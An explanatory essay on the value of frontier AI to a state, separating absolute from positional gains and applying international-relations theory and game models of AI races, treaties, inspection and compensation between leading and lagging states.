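# What Frontier AI Is Worth to a State: Absolute Gains and Gains over Rivals

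## The two parts of what frontier AI is worth to a state

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the capacity to develop them. A government that agrees to forgo it gives up two kinds of benefit. The first is benefits it would want even if it had no rivals, such as medicines, faster growth and better science. The second is advantages over other states, such as a military edge, leverage over countries that depend on its technology, and prestige. A health minister and a defence minister can therefore see different losses in the same draft treaty, and an offer that satisfies one may have no value to the other.

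On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for urgent international agreement on keeping AI under human control, and Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" on the subject when it chairs the G20 in 2027 (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The United States and China had already agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). That same month, the head of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, called for a slower pace.

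None of these steps obliges anyone to stop building. The two presidents agreed in November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, but their countries are still competing for supremacy in the technology, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would cap the scale of AI training, restrict dangerous research and verify compliance by tracking AI chips, while keeping present-day applications available. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that AI would still improve somewhat under such a cap, since better data and algorithms need no extra computing power. It also observes that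 most proposals foresee an end to the restrictions, because broad limits forgo benefits. A state would therefore usually keep today's AI and give up the next generations for some period.

### A test for telling the two parts apart

An absolute gain is a benefit whose value to a state does not depend on what other states have. A positional gain is the advantage of being ahead of a rival, so one side's gain is the other's loss. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the benefit would keep its value if every rival received it on the same day.

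A cancer drug would keep its medical value even if a rival country had it too, because patients in one country recover just as fully when patients in the other do. The country that discovered it would lose only some export income and the pride of having got there alone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes both kinds of gain in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, which is an absolute gain, and that declining to build it may simply leave it to authoritarian powers, which is a positional argument.

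Faster growth is also an absolute gain, though part of its value to a state can depend on outgrowing rivals. If every economy grew two percentage points faster, households everywhere would be richer, and exporters would have wealthier customers abroad. But no country's share of world output would change, so a government that wanted growth only to raise its share would gain nothing.

Once every rival can break into everyone else's networks, a capability for cyber-attack no longer gives any state an advantage, and each is more exposed than it was before anyone had the capability. Britain already faces some of this exposure. The Prime Minister's Office reported that the speed and nature of a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions suggested the use of AI tools, and the latest budget included another £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection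 of schools, hospitals and councils. Using the same skill to find and fix flaws in one's own systems remains valuable when rivals can do it too.

A state can also gain from controlling supplies that other states need. A state that can cut others off from chips, or from a model their hospitals run on, has leverage only as long as they cannot do the same in return. If every state had an equal hold over the others, the threats would offset one another. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a summary of work at the research organisation GovAI, Clare, Manning and Dennis note that some ways of sharing AI create dependencies which leading states may use to influence the recipients. This gain is positional because the same dependence is a cost to recipients seeking self-determination and may be an attraction to a leading state with geopolitical aims.

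Only one state can be first, so being first is by definition a gain over rivals. The first developer also gets benefits that don't depend on rank, and the two are easily confused. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a contest between two states for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. A state that wins safely receives 1. A state that loses safely receives 1 − W, where W, the "winner's advantage", runs from 0 (the loser does as well as the winner) to 1 (the winner takes everything). W therefore measures first-mover advantage, the difference between what the first developer gets and what the others get. The loser's payoff includes spillover, the part of the absolute gain that reaches states that did not develop the system.

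But W can be large for two different reasons. The winner may dominate the loser, or it may merely keep its medicines and productivity to itself, and only the domination is positional. A winner that exported the medicines would reduce W without giving up any power. Roussel and colleagues use one number to cover hostility, spillover and the speed of conversion into military advantage. This is reasonable in a model of racing, but it means we can't tell from a high W how much of the prize others could share.

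### Growth that buys an army, and freedom from a supplier

The test works better on the uses of a benefit than on the benefit itself. If AI lets one economy grow at 5 per cent a year while its rival grows at 2, after ten years the first will be about a third larger relative to the second than it was at the start. If both states keep spending the same share of national income on arms, the ratio of the first's military budget to its rival's will also rise by about a third. Its citizens' higher incomes are an absolute gain, while the rise in its relative military spending is a positional gain from the same growth. If both economies grew at 5 per cent, both states could buy more weapons, but neither would increase its military budget relative to the other's.

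Positional gains can also turn into absolute ones. Clare and colleagues give several reasons a leading state might spread its AI abroad, including that doing so could help the United States secure market share relative to China and build support for American-led approaches to governing the technology. That influence brings in revenue, which the state can spend on clinics as well as missiles. An estimate that counts growth only as an absolute gain, or military strength only as a positional one, will therefore be somewhat wrong.

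Independence from a foreign supplier is a positional gain, though a defensive one. It is harder to classify than the other gains because each state would keep the whole benefit if every state became independent, which seems to make it an absolute gain. But a state wants independence chiefly as protection against others' leverage, so it would be worth little if no foreign government could threaten to withhold anything. Its value therefore depends on what other states have, and a state that gains it also reduces its supplier's leverage.

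This affects what could compensate a state for giving up its own AI industry. Cheap access to a foreign model replaces much of the lost economic growth and medical advances, but it also deepens the dependence that the state wanted to escape. If no state builds frontier AI, nobody can withhold it, so a state no longer has to fear being denied it, though the dependence on chips and existing models remains.

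### Building, buying access, going without

A state can build a frontier system, buy access to one from a foreign developer, or go without. If it builds the system, it gets the products, the profits and any lead the system confers, but it also bears the cost. If it goes without, it benefits only from spillover, such as published science, cheaper imports, and drugs that others discover and are willing to sell.

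Most governments do not build frontier AI. Clare and colleagues describe development as concentrated in a few high-income countries and China, while use is spreading much faster. They report that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open-source models, hundreds of millions of times in all, and that the price of access to advanced models is falling quickly. For a state that can buy access, the absolute gain from building is only the extra value compared with buying, which may be modest even if AI itself is worth an enormous amount. Being able to buy does not reduce the positional gain from building in the same way, because the seller can raise the price, attach conditions or stop selling.

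*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a September statement published by the President of the Republic of Finland, fits this position. It has 22 signatures from leaders and foreign ministers, including those of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, but none from the United States or China. The signatories want stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". They ask for access, and for scientific capacity and trusted evaluation in all regions, but not for a share in the lead.

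A state without frontier AI is exposed to whatever the builders do. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new institutions, predicts that adversaries of the United States would worry that an American-only project would undermine their security, their sovereignty or the stability of their regimes. Supplying them with medicines would not address these worries. A state without frontier AI also bears its part of the shared risk, the expected harm from AI development that falls on all states, whoever builds it.

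### Giving it up alone, or together with rivals

A state that renounces frontier AI alone loses on nearly every count. It forgoes the absolute gain, except for what it can buy or pick up as spillover, and its rival takes the lead. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which argued that a unilateral moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". The delay would be an absolute loss, while China's advantage would be a positional one. The institute pointed to the head of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, who had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Renouncing alone also leaves the state exposed to danger from its rival's programme. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading country and a follower, and in its model the follower's AI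 programme can itself cause a global catastrophe.

Mutual renunciation, in which all rivals give up developing frontier AI, changes the positional part of that account because no state gains the new lead or suffers from a rival's. The shared risk also falls. But each state still forgoes the absolute gain, and now has no foreign developer to buy it from. *Agreements Have a Clock* attributes the value of a mutual agreement to each side's fear of the other's progress.

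Roussel and colleagues give two thresholds for how harmful losing control of a superintelligence would have to be before a state would pause development. One applies if its rival pauses too, and the other if its rival races on. With the settings they plot, the second threshold is considerably higher. In their model, a pause delays development for safety, and each side keeps its chance of winning afterward. The model has no term for medicines or growth that arrive late, so it is a better guide to how a pause affects a state's position against its rival than to how it affects the state's absolute gains.

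Even the positional part cancels out in a joint halt only if the states are equals. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States would give up the chance to use and extend its lead, while China would give up only the hope of catching up. The leader may therefore refuse. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models joining a treaty as a choice between unequal players and finds that a state with a high enough chance of winning will stay out if it values victory highly and thinks catastrophe unlikely. On plausible values, though, even a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning may do better to join, and the state that is behind can offer concessions to make the terms more attractive to the leader.

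### Three games

Game theory classifies such choices by how each side ranks four outcomes: it builds alone, both build, both refrain, or the rival builds alone. In the three games that recur in writing on AI races, each side ranks the rival building alone last, but the order of the other three outcomes differs from game to game.

In a *deadlock*, each state ranks the outcomes from best to worst as building alone, both building, both refraining, and the rival building alone. Each builds regardless of what the other does. Both prefer joint building to joint restraint, so a treaty to refrain would leave them worse off. Between equals, this happens when the absolute gain outweighs the shared risk, since neither has a lead whether both build or both refrain. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used payoffs in this order for each round, with unsafe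 and safe development in place of building and refraining. However, enough accumulated risk made the race as a whole a dilemma.

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, the middle two outcomes are in the reverse order, so each state's ranking from best to worst is building alone, both refraining, both building, and the rival building alone. Both states prefer a treaty to a race because the shared risk exceeds the absolute gain. But a lead is valuable enough that each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Left to themselves, both build, so an agreement needs a way to detect and punish cheating.

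In a *stag hunt*, each state most prefers that both refrain from building, followed by building alone, both building, and its rival building alone. A state refrains if it is sure its rival will too, and builds if it is unsure, so mutual restraint and racing are both stable. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, calls this a trust dilemma and argues that a race to superintelligence takes this form because its dangers are extreme. The argument depends on that premise. A government that thinks the danger is smaller, or a lead more valuable, will see a prisoner's dilemma instead.

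### The two questions

A government deciding whether to sign an agreement to forgo frontier AI needs to know which of its losses others can compensate for with money, access or results, and which would disappear if every state abstained. The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) calls in a single sentence for benefit-sharing and for restraint in AI's most destabilising applications, but these address different losses. A state that receives a generous share of AI's proceeds could still be behind a rival, and removing the rival's lead would not give the state the benefits it hoped to get from AI, such as a cancer drug.

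## Theories of why states care about gains relative to rivals

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, political scientists argued over whether states want simply to gain or to gain more than others. Liberal institutionalists held that a state cares mainly about its own benefit, so treaties and international bodies can help it cooperate even with rivals. Realists answered that no authority stands above states to protect them, a condition they call anarchy, so each state must watch whether a partner is growing stronger faster than it is. Gaining more than a partner, which realists called a relative gain, is a positional gain.

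How much a state loses by giving up frontier AI depends partly on which side of this dispute is right. If governments value being ahead for its own sake, a lead is worth as much to them in a safe world as in a dangerous one. If they want a lead for what it lets them take or defend later, its value depends on how likely anyone is to use force and how much force could achieve.

### Grieco's formula

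Joseph Grieco set out the realist view in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). He described states as "defensive positionalists", whose basic goal in any relationship is to keep others from improving their relative capabilities. Such a state will refuse or abandon a deal that brings its partner more, even if it would gain a great deal itself. He also offered a formula for how a state values a deal:

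U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and k measures how sensitive the state is to the gap between the two payoffs. A state with k = 0 would care only about its own payoff. Grieco held that k is always above zero, even among allies.

Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, applied the formula to a deal that gives a state 25 and its partner 60, a gap of 35. With k at 0.7, U is 25 − 24.5 = 0.5, which is above zero, so the state accepts. With k at 0.8, U would be 25 − 28 = −3, and the state would refuse. In general, a state that expects to gain something accepts as long as its partner's payoff is less than 1 + 1/k times its own. If k = 1, the partner's payoff must be less than twice the state's own, and if k = 5, it must be less than 1.2 times the state's own.

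The formula is more permissive than Grieco's verbal rule, under which a state refuses to cooperate whenever its partner gains more. Lieshout notes that a small gap hardly matters in the formula. A state that gets 25 while its partner gets 26 would refuse only if k were above 25. A lead also raises U at the same rate as a lag lowers it, although a defensive state should mind falling behind more than it enjoys being ahead.

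Lieshout's main objection is that Grieco left out the status quo. Zero is the right dividing line between accepting and refusing a deal only if refusing would leave both states where they are. A state may hate that an ally will gain far more from an alliance than it will, but still join because a common enemy would otherwise destroy it. A state may also refuse a deal that favours it over its partner if it is better off under the status quo.

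The remedy is to compare U for refusing with U for accepting. Suppose k is 0.8 and the state would lose 10 by refusing while its rival lost nothing. Refusal is then worth −10 − (0.8 × 10) = −18, so the state should take the deal worth −3. With frontier AI, refusing an agreement usually means racing against a rival that is also building. A government that compares a treaty with today's balance of power will misjudge how much it would lose by signing, because it cannot keep that balance by refusing.

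### Equal gains and equal abstention

The gap term, k(W − V), is zero whenever the two payoffs are equal, however large k is. This happens if both states build frontier AI and gain equally, or if neither does. The table applies Grieco's formula to four outcomes, using invented payoffs, a k of 0.8 and no spillover.

| Outcome | Own payoff (V) | Rival's payoff (W) | Gap term | Worth to the state (U) |
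|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both build and gain equally | 25 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Both refrain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both build and the rival gains more | 25 | 60 | 28 | −3 |
| The rival builds alone | 0 | 60 | 48 | −48 |

A state that stands aside while its rival builds loses 48. Two equal states can avoid that loss by renouncing frontier AI together, but they can also avoid it by both building, which leaves each 25 better off. Concern about relative gains therefore cannot explain why they would prefer joint restraint to joint building. Shared risk can explain it, because an expected harm of 30 to each state would reduce the value of joint building from 25 to −5.

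The comparison changes if the states expect unequal gains. A state that would gain 25 while its rival gained 60 prefers mutual renunciation, even though it gives up an absolute gain of 25. Its rival values the same race at 60 + 28 = 88, where the 28 comes only from being ahead, and would have to give up all 88 under mutual renunciation.

Lieshout replaced k with a weight, λ, between 0 and 1, so that a deal is worth λV + (1 − λ)(V − W). At λ = 1 a state cares only about its own payoff, and at λ = 0 only about its lead. A state at λ = 0 would be indifferent between both sides gaining 25 and both gaining nothing, so it would lose nothing by renouncing AI together with an equal. Probably no government is quite like that, since governments also want AI for uses such as treating patients. But the more a state values AI for the lead it gives over rivals, the less it loses when it and its equals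 stop together.

He also explained why the weight states give to relative gains varies. A much weaker state has good reason not to provoke a strong one, and the strong one has little to fear if the weak one becomes slightly stronger. Between near equals, even a small gain in one side's power can threaten the other, especially if neither can predict what the other will do. States therefore worry most about the gap when they are close together and similar in power. By this reasoning, the United States should be far more sensitive to Chinese progress in AI than to Kenyan progress.

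Lieshout quotes Adam Smith, who wrote in the eighteenth century that a neighbour's wealth is dangerous in war and politics but advantageous in trade. Smith wanted free trade except in industries a country needs for its defence. Lieshout adds that cooperation can, over time, lead states to care more about their own gains and less about how those gains compare with others', because states that have specialised in reliance on one another have more to lose if cooperation ends.

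### A lead as a means to later gains

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, explained the same behaviour without assuming that states value being ahead. The states in his model care only about their own welfare, but a state that gains more now may later be able to take by force what the other has, so a relative loss can lead to an absolute one. Powell varied how much states lose by fighting. If they lose little enough for force to be a real option, they cannot sustain cooperation that benefits one much more than the other. The same states can accept unequal gains if fighting would be so damaging that neither would attack.

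Miller (2024) explains in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* that economists reason about firms in this way. A monopolist behaves differently from a firm with many competitors, but economists assume that both maximise profit and attribute the difference to their constraints. Miller objects that each camp in the older debate assumed the preferences that produced its conclusion, so evidence about what states did could not settle the matter. Powell instead treats the degree of states' concern about relative gains as something to explain.

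On this view, k is a quantity that a government could try to estimate. Suppose the state offered the deal worth 25 to it and 60 to its rival owns another 100 that the rival could seize in a war. If the rival's larger gain raises the chance of a seizure by 20 percentage points, the state's expected later loss rises by 20. The deal is then worth 25 − 20 = 5, and the state accepts. At 30 points the deal is worth −5, and the state refuses. An observer who attributed the lower value to a dislike of being behind would infer a k of about 0.57 at 20 points and 0.86 at 30. If the rival would lose more in a war than it could seize, it would not attack and k would be zero.

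A state that fears a richer rival can also arm itself. Morrow (1997), in *When Do “Relative Gains” Impede Trade?*, argues that trade leaves a state better off unless it has to spend its entire gain on the military. If the rival in the example put a fifth of its 60 into arms, the state could spend 12 to match it and keep the remaining 13 of its own gain. It would lose from the deal only if the rival put more than about 42 per cent of its gain into arms. Morrow concludes that concern with relative gains should not block trade even between rivals.

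That argument assumes that the state has time to respond and that its weapons would be effective, but a sudden lead in AI might remove both conditions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a state with a decisive advantage through superintelligence could turn international anarchy into a hierarchy with itself at the top. It also acknowledges that superintelligence might develop slowly enough for states to adapt, in which case much of Morrow's reasoning would still hold. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a race makes strategic sense only if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage.

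The chance of a decisive lead also weakens a standard argument for cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma that Miller sets out, each player loses a total of 3 over three rounds of mutual cooperation, compared with 15 over three rounds of mutual defection. Players who expect to meet again therefore have a reason to cooperate. But if one player can eliminate the other, there may be no later round in which to reward cooperation or punish defection.

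Grieco, Powell and Snidal continued the dispute in an exchange titled *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco called Powell's model constructive but said it ignored other important reasons states care about relative gains. Snidal defended his finding that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows.

A direct dislike of having less could be one of those other sources. In *Cooperation under Comparison*, Stark and Kosiorowski (2026) model people whose discomfort at earning less than another person is half the income gap, multiplied by a weight for how much they mind. Suppose one person earns 20 alone, another earns 60, and together they could earn 100. The usual rule splits the extra 20 equally, so they would get 30 and 70. The poorer person gains 10 but is now 40 behind, so their discomfort is 20 times the weight. If the weight is above 0.5, the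 discomfort exceeds the gain and the poorer person refuses. Stark and Kosiorowski design a different split that both would accept.

In their model, people start comparing incomes only when they work together. Rival states compare themselves whether or not they sign a treaty, so refusing one would not spare them the discomfort. The model is a better guide to how the dislike works than to when states would refuse a treaty.

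The two explanations for why states care about relative gains predict different behaviour when states can no longer gain by using force. A state that cares about its rival's lead because it fears attack should care less once its defences are secure, while one that dislikes being second would care as much as before. Most governments probably have both motives, and their conduct in a dangerous period will not show how strong each one is.

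### What joint restraint saves

Miller goes further and argues, following the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner, that all gains states might fight over are relative, because the states are dividing something fixed, like two people splitting a dollar. For example, in 1993 China and India reaffirmed the existing line on their disputed border, which gave India less than it wanted. Miller counts any goodwill that followed as a dividend of the deal, not an absolute gain. His argument applies well to territory but not to absolute gains such as a cancer drug.

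Rivals can gain from restraint even when the prize is fixed. James Fearon, in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), points out that a purely zero-sum contest cannot make both sides worse off, because whatever one loses the other gains. If only a lead mattered, an arms race could not hurt both states and a treaty could not help both. But both states lose the money they spend on weapons and both can suffer in a war, so joint restraint can help both by saving money and reducing the danger of war.

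Rival states gain less from agreeing to give up a technology when it is also useful at home. Suppose two equal states each spend 10 on weapons that offset one another. Neither gains an advantage, so a treaty ending the spending would make each 10 better off. Now suppose that the same 10 also buys medicines and productivity worth 15, as spending on frontier AI might. A treaty would then leave each state 5 worse off, unless it also removed a danger and doing so was worth more than 5 to each.

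Fearon also describes a limit on how far rivals can safely disarm. In his model, two states repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack, and arms also improve a state's bargaining position in disputes short of war. Both would save money by cutting their forces together, but if forces fell too low, one state could build up, gain a large advantage and attack before the other caught up. Each must keep enough arms to make that plan unattractive, a requirement Fearon calls the war constraint.

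For example, suppose an attack succeeds only with three times the enemy's missiles. If each side has 1,000, a state that cheats must build 2,000 more. If each side has 10, it needs only 20 more, which it could build faster and hide more easily. States can keep fewer missiles if war would do the attacker great harm, but must keep more if the attacker would gain a lot from conquest.

A similar difficulty could arise with frontier AI. If no state had advanced systems, a small secret project might give one state a large lead. The same project would matter less if other states already had strong systems. But states that renounced frontier AI would keep their armies and, in some cases, their nuclear weapons, so a secret project would threaten them only if its products could overcome those forces.

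### Positional goods and the cost of competing for them

Economists have studied the same kind of competition among consumers. Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) for things that economic growth cannot give to everyone, such as a top job or a house in an uncrowded beauty spot. *Allocating Positional Goods* (2024) describes them as goods whose value to a buyer depends on how the buyer's consumption compares with other people's. Priority boarding, for example, is worth less to each buyer when more passengers buy it.

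Robert Frank, an economist at Cornell University, studied how such competition harms others. When one person spends money to move up, others move down without having done anything, a side effect Frank calls a positional externality. In *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class* (2004), Frank gives the example of a nice suit, meaning one that compares well with other people's suits. If every job applicant buys a more expensive suit, they all pay more and none looks better than the others.

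The waste from competing for rank depends on people caring about their rank more in some areas of life than in others. *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (2005) argues that this difference starts spending races over the goods where rank matters most. If states care more about their rank in weapons than in hospitals, the same reasoning suggests that they will spend too much on weapons and too little on hospitals.

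Frank himself made the military comparison in *Should public policy respond to positional externalities?* (2008), which finds that consumer races and arms races arise from deeply similar conditions. According to *Robert Frank (2008) on Positional Externalities* (2015), a summary of the article, the quality of a country's military depends almost completely on how it compares with others. Rivals can therefore devote huge resources to arms without changing their relative positions, and an arms control agreement could make all of them better off. For consumers, Frank proposed charges modelled on those that governments levy on pollution, which are milder than a ban. They discourage people from competing for rank but let those who value a good for other reasons keep buying it.

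Another problem is that people want some goods both for their own value and for the advantage they give over others. In *Following Arguments Where They Lead*, the economist David Friedman objects that Frank's reasoning would make each family's spending on schooling a harm to other people's children, which would imply that governments should tax schooling instead of subsidising it. He raised this with Frank and got no answer.

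The objection shows why positional externalities cannot settle policy alone, though it does not refute the idea. Schooling helps pupils compete with others for jobs, but it also teaches them to read, which is worth having even if everyone else can read. Frontier AI is more like schooling than like missiles, because some of its benefits to a state do not depend on rivals lacking it.

### Putting a value on a lead

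If Powell's explanation is even partly right, much of what a defence ministry counts as a loss relative to a rival is a forecast of later absolute losses. The ministry expects a stronger rival to take territory, impose terms of trade or cut off supplies. Two governments that want the same things can therefore value the same lead very differently if one thinks war is likely and the other does not. *If You Want to Prosper Accept Decline* (1996) observes that absolute gains can, in theory, be measured objectively, while relative gains are harder to assess.

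Forecasts also make it easy to count a loss twice. A government might record its lost leverage over a rival as a positional loss, then record the worse trade terms it expects to follow as an absolute loss. If it wanted the leverage only to get better terms, it has counted the same loss twice. When comparing a treaty with a race, it should count the expected terms once and add a separate value for rank only if it would want the lead even when leading didn't improve those terms.

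The value of a lead can therefore change while a government's aims stay the same. Better cyber-defences or secure nuclear forces would reduce it, and signs that one state was close to a decisive breakthrough would raise it. The expected length of an agreement also matters. If rivals give up frontier AI for ten years, each will still care who could restart faster afterwards, so a temporary halt removes less of the positional loss than a lasting one would.

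## Game models of what mutual renunciation cancels and what it gives up

A government that has put a value on being ahead can compare a treaty with a race by weighing that value alongside the growth, medicines and danger it expects from frontier AI. The example below does this for two equal states, using illustrative numbers. The arithmetic is the same whether a state wants a lead for its own sake, as Grieco argued, or because it fears what a stronger rival could later take from it, as Powell argued.

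### Two states and six quantities

Each state either builds frontier AI or abstains. What it gets depends on:

- *a* = 60, the absolute gain to a state that builds;
- *g* = 50, the positional gain to a state that builds alone, which its rival loses;
- *d* = 10, the cost of building;
- *s* = 0.5, the share of *a* that reaches a state as spillover if only its rival builds;
- *r*, the shared risk, which each state bears if anyone builds;
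- *b*, what each state receives if both abstain, and loses if either breaks the agreement.

If both states abstain, neither has frontier AI, so *b* has to come from other sources, such as joint medical research, trade concessions or wider use of today's AI.

| Outcome for a state | Payoff | *r* = 0, *b* = 0 | *r* = 70, *b* = 0 | *r* = 70, *b* = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It builds alone | *a* + *g* − *d* − *r* | 100 | 30 | 30 |
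| Both build | *a* − *d* − *r* | 50 | −20 | −20 |
| Neither builds | *b* | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Its rival builds alone | *s*·*a* − *g* − *r* | −20 | −90 | −90 |
| The game | | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |

With no shared risk, a state's payoff would fall from 50 to −20 if it gave up frontier AI while its rival kept building. It would lose 50 through its rival's lead and 30 of the 60 in absolute gain, since the other 30 would still reach it as spillover, but it would save the 10 it would have spent on building. If both gave up frontier AI, the state's payoff would fall only to 0. It would avoid the 50 loss from a rival's lead, but with these numbers its absolute loss would double to 60, because there would be no foreign discoveries to spill over.

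That is why the first case is a deadlock. With a shared risk of 70, abstaining together is better than racing together, but each state could still get 30 by building alone, compared with 0 for keeping the agreement. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and adding a *b* of 40 turns it into a stag hunt by removing the incentive to build alone.

### Worth signing and worth keeping

Joint abstention beats a joint race if *b* is greater than *a* − *d* − *r*. Between equals, the positional gain drops out of this comparison, as it does from Grieco's formula. But an agreement to abstain holds without enforcement only if *b* is at least *a* + *g* − *d* − *r*. This condition includes the full positional gain, *g*, because a state that cheats while its rival abstains gets the whole lead.

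At a shared risk of 70, the first threshold is −20 and the second is 30. Two states would therefore gain by signing a treaty with a payoff of zero, but each would need a payoff of 30 to keep it without inspectors or penalties. With no shared risk, the thresholds would be 50 and 100. The two thresholds always differ by *g*, so if a lead were worth nothing, any treaty worth signing would also be worth keeping.

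Inspection can close part of that gap. Let *m* be the chance that the rival discovers a breach early enough to catch up, so that the cheater ends up in a joint race. Cheating is then worth *a* − *d* − *r* + (1 − *m*)*g*. At a shared risk of 70 and a *b* of 0, this comes to −20 + 50(1 − *m*), which reaches zero when *m* is 0.6, so inspectors would need to find three in five breaches in time for the rival to catch up.

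Inspection would not be enough to deter cheating if the risk were only 30. Each state would then get 20 from a joint race and nothing from joint abstention, so a state would gain by cheating even if it were certain to be caught. Inspection can take away the lead a cheater hopes for, but it cannot replace the medicines and growth that both states gave up.

A stag hunt does not remove the need for inspection either. In the third case, abstaining leaves a state 10 better off than building if its rival also abstains, but 70 worse off if its rival builds. The state should therefore abstain only if it is at least 87.5 per cent sure that its rival will too. A larger *b* would lower the confidence required.

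That loss of 70 does not depend on the shared risk, *r*. Once the rival is building, the state bears the risk whatever it does, so building improves its position by (1 − *s*)*a* + *g* − *d*, which is 70 whether *r* is 0 or 700. Fear of a catastrophe therefore gives states a reason to stop together, but no reason to stop alone unless a second project would add to the danger.

### When one state is ahead

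If one state would win a race with probability 0.8, both would still build and get the absolute gain, but the leader would expect a relative gain of (2 × 0.8 − 1) × 50 = 30 and the laggard a relative loss of 30. At a shared risk of 70, a joint race is worth −20 + 30 = 10 to the leader and −20 − 30 = −50 to the laggard.

If *b* is 0, the leader refuses to abstain because it would give up 10, while the laggard would save 50. A treaty would leave the two states 40 better off in total. That total would be the same if they were equals, because the leader's edge and the laggard's disadvantage cancel when the two results are added, although they still affect what each state gains or loses.

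The laggard could therefore compensate the leader for stopping. Any compensation worth between 10 and 50 would leave both better off than a race. It would have to be something other than frontier AI, and the leader would need to be confident of receiving it for as long as the treaty lasted.

Such a payment gets the leader to sign but makes the laggard more likely to cheat. If the laggard pays 30, the treaty is worth −30 to it, while it could get 30 by stopping the payments and building alone, so its gain from cheating doubles from 30 to 60. If the risk is zero, no payment can make both states prefer the treaty. A race is then worth 80 to the leader and 20 to the laggard, while the treaty is worth 0 in total, so a payment would only divide a loss of 100 between them.

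### Models in which someone always builds

Most published models of AI races include the gain over rivals and the shared risk in some form. Fewer include an outcome in which no state builds frontier AI, and a model without that outcome can't show how much absolute gain states would give up under a treaty.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early example from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

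When the teams don't know how capable anyone is, their safety level equals the range of their abilities divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1. With a range of 0.5 and full enmity, which is 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.25, and disaster follows 75 per cent of the time. Halving the enmity lowers the chance of disaster to 50 per cent, and at an enmity of 0.25 the teams take every precaution. With five teams at full enmity, the chance of disaster is 90 per cent.

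Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging their projects. They also found that information can make a race more dangerous. If the two fully hostile teams knew each other's abilities, the chance of disaster would rise from 75 per cent to about 83. Some team builds AI in every version of the model, even when enmity is zero, so the model shows how rivalry makes building more dangerous but doesn't cover whether to build at all.

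A model published by the research organisation RAND has the same feature and a clearer condition for cooperation. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk. They are racing to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. The first country to develop it gets *A*, the second gets *B*, and each loses *c* if either accelerates. Countries that go at the same pace are equally likely to be first. If only one country accelerates, the other is first with probability *x*, which is less than one half.

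A country that accelerates while its rival keeps the baseline pace raises its chance of getting *A* instead of *B* by 0.5 − *x*, so it gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. If the gain exceeds *c*, each country accelerates whatever the other does, and they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger, it is stable for both to keep the baseline pace. Joint acceleration is also stable, because a country whose rival has accelerated loses *c* whether or not it accelerates too.

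Only the gap between *A* and *B* matters here. If *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.3, a country gains 12 by accelerating, so the countries can hold to the slower pace if *c* is above 12. If AGI also brings a cure worth 1,000 to each country, whoever discovers it, *A* rises to 1,100 and *B* to 1,040. The gain from accelerating is still 12, because somebody develops AGI in every branch and both countries get the cure.

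A branch without AGI would leave each country worse off than a joint baseline pace by 0.5(*A* + *B*), which is 70 without the cure and 1,070 with it. Giving up AGI would be better than a joint accelerated race only if *c* were above the corresponding figure. A government that treated *c* > 12 as a case for renunciation would be leaving out nearly everything it would lose.

Abraham and colleagues include some absolute gains when they model the race over many rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does the countries earn returns on ordinary progress. With the same numbers and a *c* of 2, accelerating brings a net gain of 10 if AGI arrives. If the chance of its arriving in a given round is one half, the slower pace must return at least 10 more per round than accelerating alone to be stable. If the chance is one in ten, about 1.1 more is enough. Restraint is easier when AGI seems far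 off, because the countries expect to earn returns on ordinary progress for longer. Somebody still gets the returns on AGI itself in the end, and Abraham and colleagues leave the possibility that it never arrives to later work.

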